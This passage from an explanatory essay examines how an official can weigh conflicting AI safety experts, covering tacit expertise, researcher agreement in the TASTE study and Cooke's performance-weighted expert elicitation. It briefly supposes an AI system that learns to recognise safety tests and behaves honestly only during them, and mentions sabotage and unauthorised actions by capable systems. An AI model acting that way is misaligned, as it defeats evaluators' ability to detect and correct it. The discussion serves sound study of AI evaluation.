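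Collins's main case is harder, because the scientists had to trust a skill before they saw it succeed. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals could keep vibrating for an unusually long time, which made sapphire attractive for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The team measured quality factors of up to 400 million, where a higher figure means a longer vibration. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland could not get above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

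In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow group came away convinced. For the next three weeks they tried and failed to get a good result from a crystal the visitor had left them. When they told him, he said he had checked his notebooks and that crystal was not so good. This would have sounded like a poor excuse to an outsider, but the group still trusted him. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they got a reading of more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

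The Glasgow group had some grounds for their trust. Their leader told Collins that the visitor would predict that some change to the apparatus would make it worse, and when they made the change, it did. They were testing his judgment on small questions with quick answers, and a person who knew no physics could have counted how often he was right. They also knew that mistakes in this experiment nearly always lower the reading, so the high Russian figures were unlikely to come from mistakes. The official has no such reassurance about A's tests, because a mistake in them can easily make a system look safer than it is.

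### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgment. Both thought of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier cases.

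An intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues predict outcomes, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander judging whether a building will collapse meets both conditions. A trader predicting the price of a single share fails the first, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it.

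A feeling of certainty is no substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate well enough to predict how they would do, and he went on feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make a person very sure. If C is certain of disaster because a dozen arguments support that conclusion, the official should find out whether they share an assumption.

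Skill also tends to be uneven. Auditors can be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily tell where that expertise ends.

Feedback can even reinforce a mistaken judgment. Kahneman and Klein borrow the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true. A safety researcher could be misled in a similar way. Suppose she believes that extra training has stopped a system from deceiving people, and every test result supports her belief. If the system has learned to recognise the tests and behave honestly during them, her feedback is quick and clear but false, and her confidence will grow with each result.

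### Where safety researchers get feedback

Much safety research consists of experiments that give results within days or weeks, such as trying to get a harmful request past a filter or checking whether a training method makes a system lie less often in a test. Someone who runs three experiments a week will have seen about 300 results after two years. That seems enough to develop real skill at guessing which experiments will work, although models are replaced so quickly that a researcher's environment is less regular than a nurse's.

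Other questions are conceptual. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for questions that have no accessible true answer and no accepted method of settling them, though people can still make progress on them by arguing. Anthropic acknowledges that reducing the risk from advanced AI involves many such questions. They include what a result on today's systems implies about far more capable ones, and whether a collection of tests justifies release.

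*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why experiments cannot replace these judgments. Nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and have to judge how closely these match what they care about. They must also judge how far separate pieces of evidence depend on the same assumptions. The paper is mainly about AI systems that do alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment on such tasks is systematically flawed too.

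Scientists in other fields have also been collectively wrong. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers cannot rely on being corrected in the same way, because they may not discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic until a dangerous system has been released.

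All three submissions mix the two kinds of judgment. A may have an excellent feel for which tests are well built, having seen many succeed and fail. But the 0.1% also depends on A's opinion that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them, and A has had little feedback on that. B can learn from experiments how to find a pattern inside a system, but it is harder to learn from them what that pattern would mean in a more capable system. C's 40% depends almost entirely on conceptual judgment. This is a reason to doubt the figure, but not to prefer A's, which also depends on a conceptual judgment that is harder to notice.

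Conceptual work can still be checked to some extent. Emery Cooper and colleagues argue that people can often judge an argument even when they cannot verify its conclusion, so they collected ratings of 951 criticisms of various positions. For one position, which claimed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, three raters gave a faulty criticism 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and a better one 0.95, 1 and 1. However, Cooper's team chose this example, and Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so many of the criticisms have had only one rater. Epoch AI describes a later version with 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments, which is still an average of fewer than 1.5 each. The official could still ask B to turn the hunch into an argument, and ask other researchers to criticize it.

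### How often safety researchers agree

Unexplained judgments would be more credible if researchers who made them separately kept reaching the same verdict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, measured how often they do. Its purpose was to test whether AI models can judge research proposals, which first required a set of human judgments for comparison.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, worked out questions that might have inspired these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. The team recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and assigned four of them to each question. Each researcher first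 scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. After discussion, agreement with judgments of any confidence fell to 49%, but agreement with strongly confident judgments was 68%. Discussion did not make the researchers agree more in general, but it may have helped them see which of their opinions they should be sure of.

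The final test set included only proposal pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. After a limit on how often each proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. Researchers from the other discussion pairs agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time, excluding seven ties. This figure combines scores from different people because often nobody else had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models did little or no better than chance.

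The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody did not know about earlier work. More careful reading would remove many of these, but it would not be enough to settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, practicality and novelty.

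A small trial in December 2025 supports the same conclusion. Baig and colleagues chose the two they thought were best from 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round, without telling the selectors that an AI had written them. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 proposals and the other last.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Under one strong assumption, agreement can be converted into accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². If a is the rate of agreement, then

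a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

For 68% agreement, 2a − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and p is 0.80.

| Judgments compared with the other pair's | Agreement | Implied accuracy (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence, before discussion | 53% | 0.62 |
| Any confidence, after discussion | 49% | No better than chance |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 0.71 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 0.80 |
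| Final set of 92 pairs | 77% | 0.87 |

These figures are imprecise. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons without ties, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way, and p could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.89. The 53% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

The rise from 0.62 to 0.87 also does not measure how much discussion improved anyone's judgment, because the filtering selected easier pairs. If errors are independent, other researchers cannot agree with a preferred choice more often than they are right themselves, so 77% agreement means they were right on at least 77% of the filtered pairs. Their accuracy over all the proposals seems to be nearer 62%. The official can expect experienced researchers to recognise a large difference in quality fairly often, but a small one much less often.

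The larger problem is that the formula assumes researchers judge independently. Suppose the field has a common taste, which each researcher follows on 87% of pairs of proposals. Any two researchers will then agree about 77% of the time, however good or bad the taste is. If the taste always favours the better proposal, each researcher is right 87% of the time, but if it does so only 60% of the time, each is right about 57% of the time. The formula also has a second solution, in which judges agree 77% of the time but are right only 13% of the time because the same misconception misleads them all.

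The study's design probably strengthened any taste the researchers shared. Baig and colleagues asked them to imagine themselves as mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme and to give preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would share. The top score was for ideas that would make a good post on Anthropic's research blog. These instructions made sense for predicting what experts prefer, but they mean that a high agreement score partly reflects knowing what Anthropic likes.

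Five AI models compared the two proposals in each pair for novelty, practicality and importance. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated more novel and less practical, and their preferences were only weakly related to the models' ratings of importance. The researchers' taste may be a shared weakness for new ideas, although the models may also be bad at judging importance.

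Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferred choices. None of the ten had more than four years of experience, so the results may not apply to senior people such as Christiano or Hubinger. The most important limitation is that Baig and colleagues had no record of how the projects turned out, so they could not compare the researchers' preferences with how useful the research was.

### Judging the work and judging the name

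Researchers can evaluate work directly, by seeing whether it achieves its purpose, or by esteem, meaning what other researchers think of it. Engineers can evaluate a bridge directly by loading it and seeing whether it holds. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so nobody can show that a piece of research helped to do it. An experiment may show that a method reduces deception in a current model, but researchers can only predict whether this will matter for later systems. When people in the field call such work good, they largely mean that researchers they respect expect it to be useful.

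Kahneman and Klein note that people who study firefighters and nurses also usually identify the experts by asking their colleagues. This is reasonable because the colleagues have seen the experts' results. A firefighter might say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. AI safety researchers have no comparable results on which to base their esteem for one another where the main danger is concerned.

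Without an outside check on the research, esteem can reinforce itself. Suppose a field has two schools, X and Y, with equal esteem. Members of X give 90% of their approval to work from X and 10% to work from Y, while members of Y give 70% to their own school and 30% to X. If each school's approval counts in proportion to its current esteem, X's share of esteem rises from 50% to 60% after one round and 66% after two, and eventually settles at 75%. X gains because its members give less approval to the other school, and the result would be the same if all of X's research were wrong. In practice, esteem would also affect who gets jobs and grants, and newcomers without time to read everything would start with the best-known researchers.

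Researchers can also reach a consensus by each working through the argument instead of relying on reputation, just as people who each multiply 48 by 17 will agree on 816. The official can therefore ask B's admirers, as with A's forty signatories, how they formed their opinion.

The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE could not defer to famous authors, since an AI model had written every proposal. They agreed hardly more often than chance until the judgments were filtered. Perhaps some of the usual agreement in the field comes from knowing whose idea it is. But the proposals were also short and came from a single model, which had already discarded its weaker attempts, so they may have been unusually hard to tell apart.

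### How much weight an unexplained judgment can carry

The best argument for listening to tacit judgment is that ignoring it would discard real knowledge. A hospital that waited for its nurses to explain their judgments would have treated some babies too late. The official also cannot avoid tacit judgment by preferring A, the adviser with the most explicit method, because A used unstated judgment to choose which thousands of tasks to try. Others may also be able to check a rare insight once somebody has had it. Kahneman and Klein observe that weaker chess players could recognise a great player's idea as right when someone led them through it, although they would never have found it themselves.

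However, intuition needs feedback to become trustworthy, and that feedback is missing on the questions where A, B and C disagree most. Researchers who trained together may share blind spots, and skilled and unskilled people can feel equally sure. An official who accepts B's unexplained judgment that something looks wrong has no principled reason to reject A's unexplained judgment that it looks fine.

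An official can check whether B's judgment is consistent without any technical knowledge. Kahneman and Klein report that people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions. An assistant with some training could relabel a set of results B has already judged and show it to B again after a few months. If B's verdict changes for no reason, the hunch was mostly noise. If it stays the same, B's judgment is consistent, though not necessarily right.

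Even a fairly accurate hunch should not change the official's mind very much. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and B's instinct is right 62% of the time whether or not the flaw exists. If B senses that something is wrong, the chance of a flaw rises to about 8%. If B were right 80% of the time, it would rise to about 17%. The 62% and 80% figures are the accuracies implied for judging research proposals, and B may be better or worse at finding flaws. Either increase could justify delaying the release for a month of further tests, which might also show whether B was right. An unexplained feeling that the system is safe should have less influence, because an official who acts on it will skip the tests that could have exposed a mistake.

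## Weighting experts by measured performance

The official could measure B's own judgment with seed questions instead of borrowing accuracy figures from other researchers. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the **classical model**, a procedure based on this idea. Experts answer seed questions as well as the target questions, and their seed scores determine how much their other answers count. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the melting of ice sheets. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, the method supported officials' decisions through a volcanic eruption that lasted more than two decades.

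### How the classical model scores an expert

In the classical model, an expert answers each question with three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one (her median), and a 95% chance of being below the highest. A seed question might ask how many of 1,000 harmful requests got past a filter in an unpublished test. If expert B answers 20, 60 and 150, B is assigning probabilities to four bins: 5% to fewer than 20, 45% to between 20 and 60, 45% to between 60 and 150, and 5% to more than 150.

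If B is well calibrated, the true answers to a long series of seeds should fall into the four bins in roughly those proportions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the mismatch, which in simplified notation is

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

N is the number of seeds, s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, and p is the share the expert's numbers implied (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). Σ sums over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

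Suppose B and C each answer ten seeds, with these results:

| | Truth below lowest number | Between lowest and median | Between median and highest | Above highest | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| B | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |

For B, T is 20 × [0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05)], or about 1.50. A calibrated expert would do at least as badly 68% of the time, so the result gives no reason to doubt B. C's ranges contained the truth only four times out of ten, when they should have done so about nine times. Fewer than two calibrated experts in a thousand would do that badly.

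Calibration alone would let vague experts do well. An expert whose enormous ranges always contained the truth, with five true values above the median and five below, would score 0.55 for calibration. The classical model therefore also measures **informativeness**, which is how narrow an expert's ranges are. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If p is the probability the expert gives a bin and r is the share of the extended range that the bin takes up, the expert's informativeness on that seed is Σ p × ln(p ÷ r). The informativeness score is the average over all the seeds. If the extended range runs from 0 to 100, answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and answers of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

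An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their informativeness score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If B's calibration score is 0.68 and C's is 0.0018, but C is twice as informative, their products are 0.68 × 1 = 0.68 and 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036. C then gets about 0.5% of their combined weight, or none if the cut-off is 0.05. Halving the width of a range changes informativeness only modestly, whereas a few more misses can divide the calibration score by hundreds. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, explain that calibration deliberately has the larger effect, because precise answers should not make up for unreliable ones.

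To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combined forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the value with the best score. This tends to give nearly all the weight to one or two experts. Some practitioners prefer a cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, thought this was not really consistent with the theory but had worked well in practice.

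The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions, using either these **performance weights** or **equal weights**, which count every expert equally. Averaging the experts' numbers instead can be badly misleading. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their limits gives a confident range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200 with either weighting.

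### Do the weights improve the answers?

Performance weights make sense if differences in skill persist from one question to the next, if skill on the seed questions carries over to the target question, and if somebody can find enough suitable seed questions. Researchers have tested the first condition most thoroughly.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi used 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If A, B and C were typical of this group and their results were independent, the chance of all three scoring above 0.05 would be under 2%.

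To test whether luck could explain the differences between experts, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the experts' answers. For a panel of 15, for example, a computer randomly assigned the 15 answers to each question to 15 imaginary experts and scored them, repeating this 1,000 times for each study. Shuffling spreads bad answers around, so if some real experts are consistently good, the average score should fall. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration beat at least 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimated that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

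This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently within a session, but weaker evidence that they differ in lasting skill, because an expert who was tired or rushed throughout would also perform consistently badly.

The researchers also tested whether weights set on some seed questions improved the answers to others. With ten questions, for example, they set the weights on eight, scored the combined forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights had the better combined score (calibration times informativeness) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this would be less than one in five million. The score with performance weights was typically 1.63 times as high. The ratio was 2.0 in studies where one expert got all the weight and 1.4 in the others.

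Nearly all of the gain came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was lower with performance weights, at 0.43 against 0.54, so whether these weights are better depends on what the decision-maker needs. An official planning how many vaccine doses to buy may accept slightly less reliable ranges if they are much narrower, but one worried about a disaster has more reason to mind if the truth falls outside the range.

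Performance weighting modestly improved single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by about 12% compared with equal weights. Most of the benefit came from asking the experts for their uncertainty, which an official can do without seed questions. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that best guesses contain so many extreme errors that averaging more of them can make the result worse, but that adding experts helps when they give probability distributions.

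The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, the researchers recalculated the weights on all 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues concluded that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. An official who told A that B had won would want to know whether slightly different seeds would have reversed the result.

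### A very large trial at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) used the classical model in 2013 and 2014 to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food, and from which foods. Seventy-two experts worked in 134 overlapping panels and answered ten to fifteen seed questions per panel. One question was to estimate the average blood lead level of children in Nigeria, as reported in a 2010 United Nations review. Another was to estimate what share of its vegetables the most import-dependent region had imported that year.

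Only four of the 72 experts (6%) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in earlier studies. Aspinall and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the experts were new to the method, worked online in several languages, and were not interviewed face to face.

Equal weights corrected the experts' poor calibration but produced very wide ranges. Average informativeness was 1.56 for individual experts and about 0.5 for the equally weighted panels. Performance weights raised the panels' average to 1.14, and only one of the 112 panels with distinct membership then had a calibration score below 0.05. Performance weights had the better combined score in 69% of these panels. This result is weaker than it looks because the panels shared many members and the comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights. In 33 earlier studies, the same kind of comparison,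 which favours performance weights, had put them ahead 97% of the time.

In the WHO data, experts who gave narrower ranges also tended to be worse calibrated, so an official should not simply trust the most confident adviser. The correlation was −0.40, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The least accurate experts accounted for most of this pattern. The relationship was much weaker among the better calibrated experts, so a method that first removes the worst can identify people who are both precise and reliable.

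### The case for equal weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question and how well it performs on questions that were not used to set the weights.

The calibration score raises a worry about honesty because it depends on overall proportions. On 20 seeds, an expert could get a perfect score by giving extremely wide ranges on 18, with the truth above her median half the time, and deliberately missing once on each side. This would lower her informativeness. Aspinall and colleagues say that honest answers maximise an expert's expected score in the long run, but an adviser with a contract at stake will see only ten or twenty seeds.

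An example in Cooke's reply shows that calibration does not measure how well a forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. Two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, spread evenly between 5% and 95%. With the first, it rains on 5% of the days she gave 5%, on 15% of the days she gave 15%, and so on. With the second, it never rains when he gives less than 50% and always rains when he gives more. A common scoring rule that rewards probabilities close to the outcome gives the second forecaster 0.835 and the first 0.665, although he is badly miscalibrated. Cooke took this to show that rewarding individual forecasts is a different aim from getting statistically accurate distributions. But an official who has to separate dangerous systems from safe ones would learn more from the second forecaster, once someone had noticed that the event always happens when he gives it more than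 50%.

Clemen tested performance weights on new questions by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights on the rest, and predicting the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke answered that this method biases the test against performance weights. If an expert got one seed question badly wrong, removing it improves that expert's score on the others, so the expert gets extra weight on exactly the question they answered worst. Cooke split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. They won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and split the other two. The later result of 42 out of 49 makes it hard to argue that the weights never help on new questions.

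Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object to unequal weights more generally. They argue that nobody has a reliable and valid measure of how well an expert knows a subject, so weights based on such measures are unlikely to help much. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation did not use extensive public performance data. Bolger and Rowe responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

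Their demand seems fair for AI. The tests described so far show that experts' scores on some seed questions predict their scores on other seed questions that the same analysts chose. They cannot show that these scores predict accuracy on the target questions, because the true answers usually stay unknown for years. The WHO, for example, still cannot look up the exact share of each disease that came from each food.

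In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues used forecasts from 58 people on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. They concluded that performance weights can improve a group's answers but that nobody can guarantee this beforehand, which is a practical reason not to choose a weighting method in advance. Users of the classical model usually agree before they start to answer the target questions with whichever pool does better on the seed questions. The official could adopt the same rule, so that nobody could choose the weights after seeing which ones favour A.

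### When one surprise affects every seed

The formula for the calibration score assumes the seeds are independent. Seeds about AI progress probably are not, because one advance in training can raise scores on many tests at once.

Suppose the official asks B for ranges on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and B gives each result a 5% chance of ending up above the highest number in its range. Suppose a breakthrough comes one year in ten and pushes half of the results above B's highest numbers. Each result then exceeds its range 5% of the time, as B predicted. But in a breakthrough year, five of the ten results exceed their ranges. If one of the others lands below B's median and four land between the median and the highest number, B's calibration score is about 0.0003, and an official who tested B that year would dismiss B despite B's perfect calibration over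 the long run.

Calleo simulated this problem in October 2026. All the experts in the table below were perfectly calibrated, so about 5% should have scored below 0.05. The last column shows how many independent seeds would give as much evidence about calibration as the strongly related ones.

| Seeds | Scored below 0.05, independent seeds | Scored below 0.05, related seeds | Scored below 0.05, strongly related seeds | Strongly related seeds are worth |
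|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.3% | 6 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 10 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 40.3% | 57.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 62.3% | 68.4% | 13 |

Asking more seed questions increases false rejections, because the formula counts each one as new evidence when it mostly repeats the old. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knew, even an unlimited number provides no more evidence than about 15 independent questions.

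Real studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. Calleo examined one study on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil and economic growth. Each used seed questions about similar quantities in different regions and periods. Their 18 to 21 seed questions gave about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these figures changed considerably with the assumptions. None of the studies was about AI, but benchmark scores seem at least as exposed to common shocks as terrorist attacks in different parts of the world are.

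Forecasts of AI progress support this suspicion. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists and generalists both underestimated progress on three benchmarks. But according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking skills.

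A surprise that affects many seeds at once also rewards the wrong people. In a breakthrough year, the best scores go to whoever always expects fast progress, and the official might mistake C's habit of alarm for insight. Testing the weights on other seeds from the same year would not expose the error, since the breakthrough would have raised C's scores on those too. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together when dividing them for such a test. For AI, this could mean setting the weights on one year's seeds and checking them on another's.

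The simplest correction is to calculate the score as if there were fewer seeds. If the ten seeds in the earlier example were counted as five, C's calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to about 0.057, and B's from 0.68 to 0.86. C would still be twice as informative as B, so C's share of the weight would rise from 0.5% to about 12% without any change in C's answers.

In Calleo's simulations, however, combined forecasts based on the corrected scores were no better than those based on the uncorrected ones, and were sometimes slightly worse. The uncorrected formula gave every expert too low a score, but the bad experts' scores were usually the most reduced. Dropping the cut-off made a bigger difference. Weighting every expert in proportion to their score produced errors on new questions that were 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights, whereas choosing the cut-off to maximise the seed score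 brought little or no gain. This favours giving A, B and C all some weight. But the simulated experts had the same biases on the new questions as on the seeds, so the results depend on the assumption that skill carries over.

### Predicting capabilities and judging safety

The main doubt about using the classical model for AI safety is whether experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Hemming and colleagues advise using seed questions that draw on the knowledge needed for the target question and have a similar format. These should be neither easy to guess nor too hard for an expert to form a judgment. Hemming and colleagues prefer predictions to questions about the past, and recommend that at least two people who know the field review the seed questions.

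Benchmark questions meet most of these conditions, but probably not the one about relevant knowledge. To predict next June's best score on a programming test, an adviser needs to know past scores, computing budgets and the plans of a few companies. The target question depends on other things, such as whether an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them, so A could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and still be poor at answering the target question.

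Other fields have this gap too. A question about vegetable imports differs from the target question of how people get food poisoning, but the WHO's experts could use the same knowledge of diets, trade and sanitation to answer both. In AI safety, the advisers disagree about which knowledge is relevant. C could object that a quiz on benchmarks tests the skill that matters least, and the official would have to settle part of the original dispute to decide whether C was right. Seed questions about safety itself, such as whether an old model contained a flaw that researchers had planted, would be closer to the target question.

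The format of the advisers' estimates is also a problem, because the classical model scores estimates of quantities, whereas A, B and C have each given the probability of a single event. Cooke and colleagues recommend turning the target question into a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that would be possible in principle but not in practice. The official might ask each adviser for three numbers estimating how many of 1,000 hospitals would report a serious unauthorised action by the system in its first year of use. The answers would be useful even without any seeds, because if A and C gave similar ranges, their disagreement would have to be about something else, such as deliberate sabotage by a much more capable system.

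Ten or twenty seeds are also too few to test very small probabilities. They can show that the truth falls outside an expert's 90% ranges far more than 10% of the time, but not whether events to which A gives a 0.1% chance happen 0.1% of the time. Even if such events happened ten times as often as A thought, 100 seeds would on average produce only one of them. The official could therefore learn that A handles ordinary uncertainty well and still have almost no evidence about the figure that matters most in A's submission.

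The choice of weights could still determine the outcome, because the equally weighted average of 0.1%, 5% and 40% is about 15%, and nearly all of that comes from C's 40%.

### Elicitations of AI risk since 2025

Researchers have recently asked large numbers of experts to estimate the risks of AI. None of their published studies appears to have weighted the human experts by their scores on seed questions, but the literature is scattered, so one that did could exist.

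*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the opinions of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To take part, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Such credentials were only a weak guide to accuracy in the Australian and New Zealand workshops. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The organisers could have scored the experts' accuracy if they had also asked about a few harms whose severity had already been measured.

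Defining the levels was difficult. The organisers first set the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot revealed that existing estimates put current damage above the original limit. Under that limit, two experts who agreed completely about the facts could have given very different answers, depending on whether they took the definition literally.

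*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assessed its experts against one another. They estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. The paper measured whether experts who were further from the group's consensus also reported wider uncertainty. Somebody who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should usually be less sure, so a low score might indicate overconfidence. But an expert who was confident, alone and right would also score badly, and the paper acknowledges that the score does not measure calibration against the truth.

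The same study found errors that could be detected without seed questions. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value for a risk factor and gave an estimate a third of that value, although the question was about how much AI would increase the risk. Another gave identical estimates for every benchmark task linked to a factor, although harder tasks should have implied more help to criminals. The official's staff could look for contradictions like these in the submissions from A, B and C before spending money on a quiz.

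*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models to simulate expert panels and concentrates on how to evaluate their risk estimates. Simulated experts would make it easy to ask thousands of seed questions. They would not help the official choose among three human advisers, and panels built from the same model could make the same errors.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is better placed to supply human scores. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers questions on subjects such as company valuations and hiring, many of which should have answers soon. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.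 Once enough of the short-term questions have answers, researchers could compare the catastrophe estimates of the most accurate members with those of the other members.

They would still have to decide how much weight to give that comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, generalist forecasters and prediction markets. It notes that weighting people by their track records can make short-term forecasts substantially more accurate, but calls extending this to long-term questions an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the official could use scores on the seed questions to reduce an adviser's influence on similar questions, but should be slow to dismiss C's views on catastrophe just because C was wrong about benchmarks.

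## What a forecasting record shows

The official may be able to learn how well advisers A, B and C predict without giving them a quiz, because they have probably been making predictions about AI for years in papers, interviews and tournaments. An expert's **track record** is a set of past predictions or judgments compared with what turned out to be true. Goldman had high hopes for track records, but nobody can score most of what experts have said in public, and the rest is easy to misread.

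### What makes a record usable

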